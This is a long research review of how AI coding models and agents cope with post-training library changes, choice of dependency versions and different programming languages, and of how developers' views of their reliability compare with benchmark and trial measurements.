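Putting the right documentation in the prompt usually helps when a model's knowledge is out of date. It raised success on Rust changes made after the training cut-off by 13.5% on average. On GitChameleon 2.0, it raised the success rate of GPT-4.1 from 48.5% to 58.5% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 48.8% to 56.1%. The best model with documentation, Claude Sonnet 4, still solved only 59.4% of the problems. The search system behind these results retrieved only about half of the relevant pages, so some of the remaining failures may be due to missing documentation.

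Ashik and colleagues avoided the search problem by giving models the correct page. They collected 270 changes that Python libraries made after December 2023, later than the training cut-offs of the 11 models they tested, and asked the models for a short example of each function. One prompt contained a brief description of the change, and another added the full documentation. Another model judged whether each program had at least tried to use the new form. The researchers then ran the programs that passed this check, using the library version that introduced the change.

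| | Description only | Description and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that tried to use the new form | 74.6% | 92.9% |
| Of those, programs that ran | 42.6% | 66.4% |

Multiplying the two rows gives a rough overall success rate of 32% without the documentation and 62% with it. Asking the model to reason first, then check its code against the documentation, raised the share of programs that ran from 66% to about 74%.

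Ashik and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to a conflict between what the model learned in training and the information in the prompt. Their strongest evidence comes from existing functions that had changed, for example by gaining or renaming a parameter. With documentation, only 58% of the programs that tried the new form of these functions ran, the lowest share among the three kinds of change. For GPT-4o mini, adding documentation lowered this share from 78% to 70%.

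Their analysis of errors, however, suggests that outdated knowledge of the library is a minor cause. With all the help available, the 11 models failed to adopt the change in 195 of 2,970 programs, and only about 16% of those 195 used the old function. In another 781 programs, the model tried the new form but the code did not run, most often because of wrong parameters. Nearly 100 of the 270 changes were new functions, which had no older version for the models to have learned. Most of these failures seem to come from difficulty following unfamiliar documentation.

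The models were small or old, with training data from 2023 or earlier, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current models. The test was also lenient in one respect, because it counted any program that ran as successful, even if its output was wrong.

Retrieved documentation can also lead models to make errors. In a VersiBCB task that asked for skewness and kurtosis, a model with retrieved documentation calculated skewness twice. Retrieval raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on VersiBCB by only 0.6 points for new code and 1.5 points for adapted code.

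### What agents gain from the installed version

The pinned version of a library is usually installed on the machine where an agent is working, so the agent does not have to rely on memory or web pages. It can check whether a function exists, read its source code, or run the program and look at the error. In one GitChameleon 2.0 problem, GPT-4.5 called a SciPy function on a batch of matrices. The pinned version, 1.8.1, accepted only one matrix at a time and raised an error. After seeing the message, the model called the function on each matrix separately, and the program passed.

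One round of feedback from a visible test written for the specific library change raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 48.8% to 65.9% and GPT-4.1's from 48.5% to 63.4%. A real project may not have such a test.

Misra and colleagues also tested agents that could search the web, with and without a sandbox (an isolated environment where the agent can run code with the right libraries installed). The sandbox helped in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 40–44% to 51–55%. GPT-4o's score rose from 24–34% to 33–50%, but it had scored 49% in a single attempt without any tools, so web search without a sandbox seems to have lowered its score.

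Even with access to the terminal and the internet, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.8%, the same as the model had scored in one attempt. The agents tested date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones are probably better at using the installed library.

Cipollone and colleagues argue that a model looks up documentation only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge, and that an outdated call does not reveal such a gap if it still runs. They did not test this argument, since the models in their study had no tools.

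Newer agents still make incomplete use of installed libraries. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs with a mature library installed and instructions to read its documentation, but they often rewrote features the library already had. They scored 61.5 out of 100 for simplicity, where 100 means a program as compact as an expert's and 50 means one twice the size. The rewriting did little harm to correctness, since agents without any library passed about 86% of the tests, almost the same as the best results with one. In the Bessel problem, however, rewriting the function caused the failure.

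Running code and fixing what fails should therefore remove most calls to missing functions, if the program or a test reaches them. It is less likely to remove deprecated calls, which at most produce a warning, or calls whose behaviour has changed without causing an error.

### Which versions models choose

In a new project, the model may choose the library versions itself. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (May 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues gave ten models 1,000 questions from Stack Overflow and asked for the versions either in a comment beside each import or in a `requirements.txt` file. If a model named no version, they used the newest release as of February 2026, much as an installer would. They then checked each version for known security flaws. To see whether the programs worked, they repeated the exercise with 724 BigCodeBench tasks that come with tests.

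| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries given a version, in comments | 95% | 88% | 91% |
| Libraries given a version, in `requirements.txt` | 6% | 15% | 8% |
| Tasks with a vulnerable version, comments | 46% | 51% | 51% |
| Tasks with a vulnerable version, `requirements.txt` | 28% | 34% | 31% |
| BigCodeBench tasks passed, comments | 49% | 7% | 18% |
| BigCodeBench tasks passed, `requirements.txt` | 48% | 49% | 51% |

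Across all ten models, between 37% and 56% of tasks had at least one vulnerable version when the models wrote versions in comments. Some of this risk would exist whatever versions the models chose, although Wang and colleagues treat it as one that the models introduce. GPT-5.4 named almost no versions in its `requirements.txt` files, so nearly all of those libraries were the newest releases. Even so, 28% of its tasks included a vulnerable version, compared with 46% when it wrote versions in comments. Its own choices therefore account for roughly 18 of those 46 points. The most common vulnerable version, Django 6.0.1, came out in January 2026, after the training data of nearly all the models ended, so the researchers must have filled in most of its 400 appearances.

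The study also included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, which raises the rates. A flaw in a library may not affect a program that uses only other parts of it.

The installation failures are clearer evidence that models chose versions poorly. About 11% of the version numbers in comments did not match any published release. For example, models often wrote `opencv-python==4.8.0`, although that library's real version numbers have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74. Depending on the model, the typical version chosen was 9 to 31 months older than the model's training cut-off.

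Old library versions often fail to install on a newer Python. The main experiment used Python 3.12, which no longer includes a module that many older packages need for installation. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's BigCodeBench programs, 88% installed and passed a type check under Python 3.10, but only 22% did under Python 3.12. The model's 7% pass rate therefore largely results from combining old libraries with a newer Python, and is a poor measure of the code's quality. To confirm this, Wang and colleagues kept failing programs unchanged and tried library releases up to three steps away from the chosen one. Depending on the model, this fixed 17% to 55% of the installation failures they tested.

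Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions made almost no difference to security, but supplying a suitable version for each library cut the share of tasks with a vulnerable version to 11% for GPT-5.4, 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate on BigCodeBench from 7% to 46%. GPT-5.4 already had few installation failures, and its pass rate stayed just below 50%. With suitable versions supplied, adding function signatures from the installed packages changed pass rates by −4 to +2 points, and six of the ten models did slightly worse.

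An agent that runs the installer would see most of the installation failures, as it would when a package does not exist, and could pick another version. A vulnerable version installs normally, so the agent will probably keep it unless a separate tool checks the project's libraries against a list of known flaws.

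## What practitioners say about reliability, and what shapes their view

Working programmers see only some of these differences because most use a few languages and libraries and judge an AI tool by how it does on their own tasks. Researchers have collected their views through interviews, diaries, product reviews and surveys. Several well-known programmers have also argued publicly that AI tools work best with a particular language or kind of language.

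### What developers report

Li, Arony and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tool Use and Adoption in Software Development by Individuals and Organizations*, interviewed 26 practitioners and surveyed another 395. They write that every interviewee who used a less popular language named language support as the improvement they wanted, though that may be only a few people. One interviewee had little success using AI tools with an old test framework, and speculated that the model might have seen too little code that used it.

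In Li and colleagues' survey, 90 of 141 respondents (64%) agreed that they used AI tools less because the tools had no information about their environment, such as software versions and hardware. The researchers invited GitHub users who had starred AI coding projects, and under 3% replied, so the answers come from people with a strong interest in the subject.

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, October 2024) reports on a trial of GitHub Copilot at a large software company in summer 2023. For three weeks, engineers wrote a short entry at the end of each working day, 1,235 entries in all. One participant, who was working on Android build files, wrote that Copilot was "just guessing", and found that it got more wrong than right in YAML and JSON configuration files. Another found its suggestions sensible in C# but never relevant in JSON.

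Butler and colleagues conclude that Copilot works poorly with less common languages and file types, and expect models to improve at niche languages. That fits the Android build files but not JSON, which is one of the most common file formats. A configuration file mostly contains names and values specific to one project, which a model cannot predict no matter how much JSON it was trained on. In one entry, a participant needed a new identifier, but Copilot copied the one from the next item in the file.

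Users are sometimes happy with language support. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *"My productivity is boosted, but ..." Demystifying Users' Perception on AI Coding Assistants*, read 361 reviews of 32 assistants for the editor VS Code, selected from its marketplace as of November 2024. Reviewers mentioned support for particular languages 28 times, 20 times favourably and six unfavourably. It was the third most-liked feature, although some reviewers complained about niche languages. Reviewers named 13 languages in all, so each averaged only about two mentions.

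Opinions are more negative in a much larger collection. *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, October 2026) analyses 14,714 posts made between August 2023 and November 2025 on the forum of Cursor, a code editor built around AI. Of the 959 posts about the editor, the coding experience and language support, 55% were negative and 13% positive, compared with 45% and 18% of all posts. But this category also covers autocomplete, navigation and testing, so it is unclear how many of the complaints concern languages. People also tend to visit such a forum when something has gone wrong.

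Scientists often work in languages that professional developers use less. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, September 2026) draws on survey responses that 506 researchers, nearly all in the United States, gave in July and August 2025. Of these, 70% used Python, 56% R and 31% MATLAB. Each described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool.

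Several users had turned to the tool because they did not know a language well. One preferred SAS, a statistics package, but had to work in R because nobody else in the research group used SAS. Another was used to Python and found C++ errors completely unfamiliar. A participant in the Copilot trial wrote that the barrier to starting a new language had become very small. Users may therefore welcome the tools most in the languages they know least, even if the models are no better at those languages.

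None of these five studies reports trust or satisfaction by language. Their only evidence of weak results in uncommon languages is individual complaints, which show that some developers had the problem but not how common it is.

### The case for typed languages

In GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*, Cassidy Williams, a director at the company, argues that AI strengthens the case for type checkers. Developers are more likely to miss subtle errors when they haven't written every line, and a type checker can catch some of these. Types also act as a contract that code from any source has to meet.

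Williams supports this with Mündler and colleagues' 94% figure for type errors and asks readers to imagine that share of their failures disappearing, but most of the failing programs in that experiment had compiled. She also reports that TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025. GitHub attributes this partly to frameworks that set up new projects in TypeScript by default, and describes the evidence for a link with AI as correlational. Her main argument, that unfamiliar code needs more checking, does not depend on the 94% figure or TypeScript's ranking.

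Simon Willison (2026), who helped create the Python framework Django, wrote in February that he might be coming round to types after more than 25 years as a programmer. He had resisted them because they slowed him down when he was trying things out, but now a coding agent writes them for him. He does not claim that agents make fewer errors in typed code, so a finding like Evil Martians', that types brought no clear gain in success, would not contradict him.

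### The case for Elixir

In Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, José Valim, who created Elixir, starts from the language's first-place result in AutoCodeBench. He explains the result with three features of the language, but Elixir came first at least partly because its problems were easier than those in other languages.

The first is immutability, which means that a function cannot change a value that another part of the program is using. For example, if an Elixir program looks up a project's manager and then updates the project's version number, the update cannot change the manager the program already looked up. In many object-oriented languages it could, and a programmer or a model would have to read the update's code to find out whether it did.

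Valim also points to documentation and stability. Elixir programmers can have their tests run the examples in the documentation, so the examples that models learn from are likely to be correct. Elixir has stayed on version 1 since 2014, and its main web framework, Phoenix, which first appeared that year, is now on version 1.8. According to Valim, everything written about either in the past decade still works.

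The stability argument has some support from Python, where models do worse on library functions that have changed between versions. Immutability probably had little effect on the benchmark result, because the problems are short and leave few places for a hidden change. It could matter more in a large project. For agents, Valim cites Elixir's fast compiler, its detailed warnings, and how few other services an Elixir application needs to run. He admits he has no measurements for this part. He also recommends Tidewave, a tool from his own company that lets an agent inspect a running application.

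### Ronacher on Go, and on whether the choice still matters

In June 2025, Armin Ronacher recommended Go for new server software. Its tests run with a simple command and skip whatever has not changed, whereas agents working in Rust sometimes got the test command wrong. Go is also simple, and its libraries change little. Python gave his agents more trouble, partly because some of its tools pass values to functions without showing this in the code. Willison (2025) linked Ronacher's excellent results with Go to the work he had done to make tests, logs and other tools easy for the agent to use. Other Go programmers might not do as well without that work.

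Ronacher gave a more general account in *A Language For Agents* (February 2026). He considers it obvious that agents do better in languages that are common in their training data, but thinks that tools and how quickly a language changes matter too. Zig, a young language that changes quickly, was passable if he pointed the agent to the right documentation. Swift was well represented in the training data, but agents struggled with the tools for building Apple applications. Ronacher was also using JavaScript where he would once have used Python, because his agents did much better with TypeScript. In 2025 he had complained that they largely ignored its types.

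In August 2026, Ronacher went further, writing in *Fast and Hard Code* that language models make the choice of programming language "much less consequential" than it used to be (Ronacher, 2026). An agent can rewrite a program in another language, and programmers can use languages they have never learned. He had noticed people releasing Rust code who might not have chosen Rust before, and he thinks a language's marketing now influences the choice much more.

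Ronacher argues that a bad choice of language is now easier to reverse, and that some of a language's difficulty no longer falls on people. This does not mean that models make equally few errors in every language. His evidence is projects he has come across, such as a coding agent written in Zig, so it leaves out attempts that failed before anyone published them.

### Errors that are easy or hard to notice

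Developers can judge a tool only by the errors they notice, and languages differ in which errors they report. Security flaws are especially easy to miss because a program with one usually builds and runs normally.

Kharma, Choi and colleagues (*Security and Quality in LLM-Generated Code*, 2025) had five models from 2024 solve 200 tasks in each of Python, Java, C++ and C. About half of the tasks involved known security weaknesses. The researchers wrote tests for each of the 4,000 programs, scanned the code with two tools that look for flaws without running it, and reviewed the vulnerabilities by hand. C and C++ had more security findings than Python and Java. The findings included memory faults, passwords or keys written directly into the code, and misuse of encryption.

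Python and Java manage memory automatically, which explains why they have fewer memory faults. It does not explain the hard-coded passwords, which a programmer can write in any language. The scanners may account for some of the difference, because they apply different rules to each language. *AI Makes Golang One of the Best Languages*, a post on a personal website, attributes agents' trouble with C and C++ to training data, because so much existing code in those languages contains memory bugs. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

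Whether a program compiles is a poor guide to such flaws. In tests by Kharma and colleagues, 96% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's C programs compiled, compared with 95% of its Java programs. A programmer who judged the model by that measure would have considered it about as reliable in C as in Java. The measure also overstates reliability in Python, where three models scored 100%, because the researchers checked Python files only for valid syntax. That check doesn't catch a missing import, which causes an error only when the program runs.

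Developers report that errors are worse when they are hard to see. Code that looks correct but isn't was among the most common complaints in the Copilot trial. One participant said that suggestions that were nearly right but missed something basic were often worse than code that looked bad from the start. Another accepted a whole function in which some property names did not exist and others existed but were wrong, and found such mistakes harder to spot when reading finished code than when writing it.

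Developers would therefore underrate models in strict languages and overrate them in lenient ones. If a model makes ten mistakes in Rust and ten in Python, the Rust compiler might report eight, while only four of the Python mistakes cause a crash that day. The Rust programmer would see twice as many errors, although more bugs would remain in the Python code. The effect could reverse with an agent, which repairs most compile errors before anyone sees them. This is only a plausible account, and testing it would require asking developers to rate generated code with a known number of faults in each language.

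### The reviewer's own skill

In their survey of researchers, O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their confidence in doing the task alone, in the AI tool's ability to do it, and in their own ability to judge the result. Confidence in doing the task alone rose with experience, while confidence in the tool did not change. People with less than about four years of experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, and people with more tended to do the reverse. The survey measured years of programming in general, not skill in a particular language.

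People's confidence in judging the result was not reliably related to how they said they had checked it. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in themselves (0.30). Just over half of the accounts mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. A researcher who feels sure that generated R code is correct may therefore have checked it no more thoroughly than one who has doubts. The accounts include only the checks that people thought to mention, and they leave out tasks for which people distrusted the tool too much to use it.

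The product reviews show a similar contrast between beginners and experienced developers. Lyu and colleagues found that 14 of 15 junior developers called an assistant helpful, while two of five experienced developers saw limited value in it. The samples are tiny, and a tool that developers find helpful may not be accurate.

Weak knowledge of a language could distort a developer's judgement in either direction. A Python programmer who asks for Rust code may not notice that it copies data needlessly or avoids the compiler's safety checks, and so may think too highly of it. The same programmer may also give up on a program that an experienced Rust programmer would fix in seconds. None of these studies compared the same developers' judgements in a language they knew well and one they did not.

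### Time, cost and older models

Developers also judge tools by the time and money they use. In the Copilot trial, some participants felt that checking the suggestions cancelled out the time saved. On the Cursor forum, 94% of posts about slow or stuck responses were negative and none were positive. Cost was another frequent complaint, especially unexpected usage limits. Ronacher suggests judging how well agents work with a language by counting the changes they make to files and the attempts they need for common tasks.

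Such a count can rank languages differently from a pass rate. Wu and colleagues' agents used more tokens in OCaml than in Python, although the stronger models solved nearly all the problems in both. An OCaml programmer would wait longer and pay more for programs that passed about as often, and might well call the tool less reliable. Developers' dissatisfaction with slow and expensive tools is well documented, but its effect on how they rate particular languages is a reasonable guess.

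Practitioners' opinions can also be based on models they no longer use or have never used. Half of the engineers who answered Butler and colleagues' first survey had no experience with AI coding tools, so their opinions were based on what they had heard. Of those with little or no experience of Copilot, 44% thought such tools useful in their job, compared with 86% of regular users. After three weeks of using Copilot, newcomers liked AI coding tools more and found them more useful, but did not trust them more. At the start, about 20% of regular users trusted the code, about the same share as among the others.

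This suggests that opinions about usefulness change more readily than trust. The trial was short and involved a single tool, so it does not establish that a bad experience with, say, Rust in 2023 still affects a developer's view in 2026. Ronacher updated his views quickly, changing position more than once between June 2025 and August 2026, but he uses agents far more than most people. Published research also lags behind the models. The survey of researchers appeared more than a year after its respondents answered, and most of them named ChatGPT as their main tool.

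### The kind of work, and loyalty to a community

People use different languages for different work, so a complaint about a language may come from the task. Most software developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed estimated that AI tools saved them 5% to 25% of their time, while some people in AI and research roles estimated that they saved 50% or more of their coding time. Li and colleagues suggest that the estimates differ because AI engineers write more standard, structured code and privacy rules hold back other developers.

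Some kinds of work are also easier to check. Researchers were more confident in judging AI output when they had asked for a chart than when they had asked for help with a bug. Several treated the chart itself as proof that the code worked, and one probably accepted such code immediately. Someone who mainly draws charts in R and someone who mainly fixes bugs in C++ could therefore form very different opinions of a model that was equally good at both languages. Models also tend to choose Python when nobody names a language, so many people's impressions of AI-written code are probably based on Python.

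There is good evidence that tasks affect practitioners' confidence. The survey recorded which languages people used but did not compare their confidence by language, so we don't know how much of the difference in opinion between languages is due to tasks.

Loyalty to a community is harder to establish as an influence. Valim created the language he recommends, and Endoh helps maintain Ruby, which his test favoured. Their interests are a reason to check their evidence, but do not refute it. Loyalty evidently does not settle everyone's opinion, since Ronacher, a long-time Python developer, has argued against Python, including its use of indentation to mark blocks of code, and Willison gave up a preference he had held for decades.

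Other people's opinions seem to matter. Butler et al. cite earlier research which found that colleagues and trusted online personalities influenced whether developers adopted new security tools, though judgements of reliability may work differently. Claims about languages also spread from one post to another. GitHub's article repeats the 94% figure, the post in favour of Go cites GitHub's report on the growth of typed languages, and Valim wrote his article after a popular video about the Elixir result. A developer who sees the same claim in several places may mistake it for several separate findings.

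## Whether practitioners' views match the measurements

Developers form opinions about AI tools mostly from their own work, while the measured error rates come from benchmarks that few of them have run. To check whether the opinions are right, researchers would need both developers' opinions and measured error rates for the same work.

### What a proper test would need

A study could recruit developers who regularly work in two languages, such as Python and Rust. For each language, they would estimate how many of a particular coding agent's next 100 changes would be correct. The same agent would then attempt tasks from the developers' own projects, and hidden tests would score its changes. The researchers would have to specify whether the estimates cover the agent's first draft or the change it finally submits, because gaps between languages are often much larger for drafts.

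Suppose a developer expects 80 correct changes in Python and 60 in Rust, and the agent achieves 70 and 68. The developer expected a gap of 20, but the real gap is two. Asking each person about both languages separates a wrong belief about Rust from a general tendency to trust or distrust the tool. If each language had different tasks, the study would also need about 350 tasks per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 70% and 60%.

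No published study has compared practitioners' views of error rates by language or library with measured rates. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, wrote in May that it knew of only one study with survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. That study, METR's own 2025 trial, measured how long tasks took, and its main result covers all languages together.

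The surveys recorded what practitioners said and did not measure error rates. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) asked people to report their main language and the share of AI-generated code they kept. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed the same 95 engineers twice, six months apart, about their perceptions, and also asked for their main language. In the product reviews that Lyu and colleagues read, 43 comments concerned the accuracy of suggestions, but they counted comments on language support separately, so the totals do not show in which languages users found the suggestions accurate.

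### Impressions set beside records of work

METR's trial is the clearest evidence that developers can misjudge how a tool affects their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The developers recorded the times themselves for each task, so their overall impression contradicted their own records.

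Developers could still be right about differences between languages. Someone who overrates a tool equally everywhere can correctly judge that it does better in Python than in Rust. The trial also concerned working time rather than correctness. Error rates may be even harder to judge than durations, because some faults come to light only months later, but the trial did not test that.

In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new participants (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back tasks they did not want to do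 without it. The true gain was therefore probably larger, and developers who felt faster by early 2026 probably were faster.

Practitioners may still be far off about the size of the speedup. The median respondent in METR's May survey of 349 technical workers reported working three times as fast with AI, whereas the 18% cut in time in the experiment means working about 1.2 times as fast. The two figures come from different people and tasks, and the experiment probably understates the gain. But METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey.

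*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a survey of 62 developers with two years of activity logs from 800 users of JetBrains code editors. Half of these 800 used the company's AI assistant regularly by 2024, and the other half never used it. Deletions grew by about 102 a month for each AI user and by 8 for each non-user. Half of the survey respondents said that AI had not changed how often they edited their code.

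Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes developers' work in ways the developers don't always see. Their survey supports this less than they suggest, because 43.5% of respondents said they edited more and only 6.5% said they edited less. Respondents were not matched to the logs, so the comparison can't show that any particular developer misjudged their own habits. The logs come from editors for different languages, such as PyCharm for Python and PhpStorm for PHP, so JetBrains could probably produce results by language, but the study gives only totals.

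### Accepted suggestions

Some records of real use are broken down by language, but they show what developers did with AI-written code, not how often the code was correct.

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) is one of the oldest studies and the closest in design to a proper test. It matched 2,047 GitHub Copilot users' survey answers to their usage records. Users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw, and acceptance was higher in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that AI may have a relative advantage in untyped languages, where conventional tools can infer less about what comes next.

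People who accepted more suggestions felt more productive, but the correlation was only 0.24. Acceptance explained about 6% of the variation in perceived productivity between users, but 38% of the variation in its average between languages. It predicted perceived productivity better than whether the accepted code was still unchanged up to ten minutes later. Users' impressions therefore seem to depend more on how a suggestion looks when it appears than on whether it lasts.

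The languages rank differently in other data. *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024) reports a trial of Copilot in government software teams, in which developers accepted 27.8% of suggestions in TypeScript, 20.6% in Python and 5.0% in Java. The Java rate appears to be based on only 49 accepted suggestions. The trial did not control how many people used each language, and the paper calls the comparison inconclusive.

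*Transforming Software Development* (2024), a study of Copilot at one company, instead reports time savings of about 45% in Java, second only to JavaScript at nearly 50%. In *GitHub Copilot* (2024), a test on LeetCode problems, Copilot also solved more problems in Java and C++ than in Python and Rust. The low acceptance in government teams is therefore poor evidence that Copilot wrote bad Java.

Copilot's performance in C++ varied with the kind of work. It did well on LeetCode problems, but at the company it often failed to produce useful C and C++ code and left out basic checks. The company's C and C++ components had to process data with very little delay, which is much harder than solving a contest problem.

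Developers also often accept a suggestion before they can know whether it is correct. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor extension that shows two models' suggestions at once and records which one the user picks. The median choice came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, too soon for most people to have run the code. Users were less likely to pick either suggestion when the models were slow. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that suggestions were more likely to be accepted by developers and in projects that had accepted many before. A language's acceptance rate may therefore partly reflect the habits of the people who use it.

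Chi and colleagues also used Copilot Arena's 11,604 votes to compare preferences by language and type of task. One model's advantage over another changed substantially between Python and all other languages combined in 6 of 90 comparisons, and between web development and algorithm problems in 28 of 90. Chi and colleagues infer that models that do well in Python will probably do well in other languages. But combining the other languages could hide a large gap in one of them, such as the Rust gaps that Multi-LCB found for some models. Each vote also compares two models in the same language, so if both wrote worse code in Rust, the votes would not show it.

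### Merged changes and AI-written files

Coding agents often submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a project can merge into its code or close. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents' security-related pull requests on GitHub. Projects merged 68.3% of them in Python, 61.7% in Go, 60.0% in Java, 56.5% in TypeScript and 51.2% in Rust. Rust also ranks last of these five languages in some single-attempt tests, but its merge rate may rest on few cases. The exact figure, 51.16%, could come from as few as 43 pull requests, 22 of them merged, and the standard error would then be nearly eight percentage points.

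A different mix of agents in each language could also account for the gap between Python and Rust. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects merged 82.6% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent and 43.0% of those from Copilot. If these rates were the same in every language, a language in which Codex wrote 80% of the pull requests and Copilot wrote the rest would have an overall merge rate of 75%. If Codex wrote 40%, the overall rate would be 59%. The kind of change also matters, since projects accept documentation more readily than changes to how a program works, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

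The receiving project can matter even more. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied fixes that agents submitted to make programs faster. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. No measured property of the fixes made as large a difference. Adjusting for the project can also change which agent looks best. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Codex has the highest unadjusted merge rate, but after adjusting for the project, its estimated merge probability is 73.5% and Claude's is 84.3%.

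Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that differences between projects account for about two fifths of the variation in how long agent pull requests stay open, even after controlling for each project's main language. Of the agent pull requests that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. The developer who launched the agent may have checked some of these privately first, so a quick merge doesn't prove that nobody read the code. But a merge rate doesn't distinguish quick merges from those that followed a long review.

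Projects also close pull requests for reasons unrelated to errors. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 17.3% of rejected bug fixes closed automatically because of inactivity, compared with 6.9% rejected for failing builds. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects merged 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of comparable human ones. A flawed approach or poor code accounted for only 4.4% of the rejected Claude Code pull requests.

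The amount of AI-written code in a language is even weaker evidence of its error rate. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, ran a detector of AI-written code on changes to 1,000 popular GitHub projects. It flagged 45.4% of TypeScript files, 27.3% of C files and 25.4% of Java files. They attribute TypeScript's high share partly to its types, which they believe help models write better code.

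The detector is too inaccurate to support that conclusion. On a test set, it recognized 72% of AI-written files, and its accuracy and recall imply that it also flagged about 29% of human-written files. At that rate, it would have flagged more Java and C files than it did even if people had written all of them. The human-written test files date from 2008 to 2010, before TypeScript existed, so the detector's error rate on human-written TypeScript is unknown. Even an accurate share of AI-written files would measure how much developers use AI in a language, which also depends on the kind of software they write in it.

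### Five common beliefs

These records are not enough to establish what developers believe about languages, so the verdicts below are based mainly on the benchmarks and experiments. The last two columns list what each belief is usually about and what researchers measured, because the two often differ.

| Belief | Verdict | What the belief is about | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models do worse in rare languages | Supported | Mostly first drafts | First drafts, agents' final results and cost |
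| Typed languages make agents more reliable | Supported only in some settings | Final results | Compile errors in drafts, repairs, final results and time |
| One named language is best for AI | Unsupported | Final results and ease of work | First drafts for Elixir, cost for Ruby |
| New library versions cause failures | Supported | Errors in drafts or finished code | Mostly first drafts |
| The language no longer matters | Supported only in some settings | Final results and the cost of switching | Errors and token costs |

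Developers who complained about uncommon languages were mostly using tools that suggest code without running it. The strongest evidence for their complaint also comes from single attempts at writing code. In Giagnorio and colleagues' tests, models did much worse in languages with little public code, and extra training on Gleam narrowed the gap. The gap is smaller for agents, although Luu's agents still tended to do badly on larger programs in obscure languages.

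People who recommend typed languages for agents are usually talking about finished work, but the 94% figure they cite describes compile errors in first drafts. In real projects, Evil Martians found no clear advantage for typed languages, and Meta's gain from a type checker was small enough that it could be noise. The evidence that types help is better for weaker models. Type messages helped the weaker of Krishnamurthi and Flatt's two models far more than the stronger one, and *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* suggests the same for TypeScript. None of this tests GitHub's argument that type checkers catch errors that developers miss in code they did not write.

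If one language suited AI best, it should come first across different kinds of tests and models. Elixir came first in AutoCodeBench, but the Elixir problems were easier, and Ruby cost the least in Endoh's small task. Earlier tests cited by Gu and colleagues found Copilot most accurate in Java and Gemini in JavaScript, while ChatGPT was about equally good across languages. No experiment has given several languages equally good tools and found that the same one did best across models and tasks.

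Models did worse on Rust changes made after their training data ended, and on Python functions that had changed between library versions. This matches complaints in Li and colleagues' survey that tools lacked information such as software versions. New releases are only part of the problem, because models also write newer calls for projects that use old versions, or choose old versions that no longer install. An agent that runs its code can find many of these errors, but the best evidence on agents comes from 2025 models.

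**Whether the language still matters.** Ronacher's version of the belief that language matters less now is mostly about the consequences of a bad choice. As a claim about errors, the belief is most accurate for strong agents that work in common languages and can run good tests. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of Wu and colleagues' contest problems in all four languages, though it used fewer tokens in Python. The belief can be badly wrong for single attempts, since some models that did well in Python did much worse in Rust. Programs that pass their tests can also differ in ways that matter later, such as the memory faults that Luu found in his agents' C programs.
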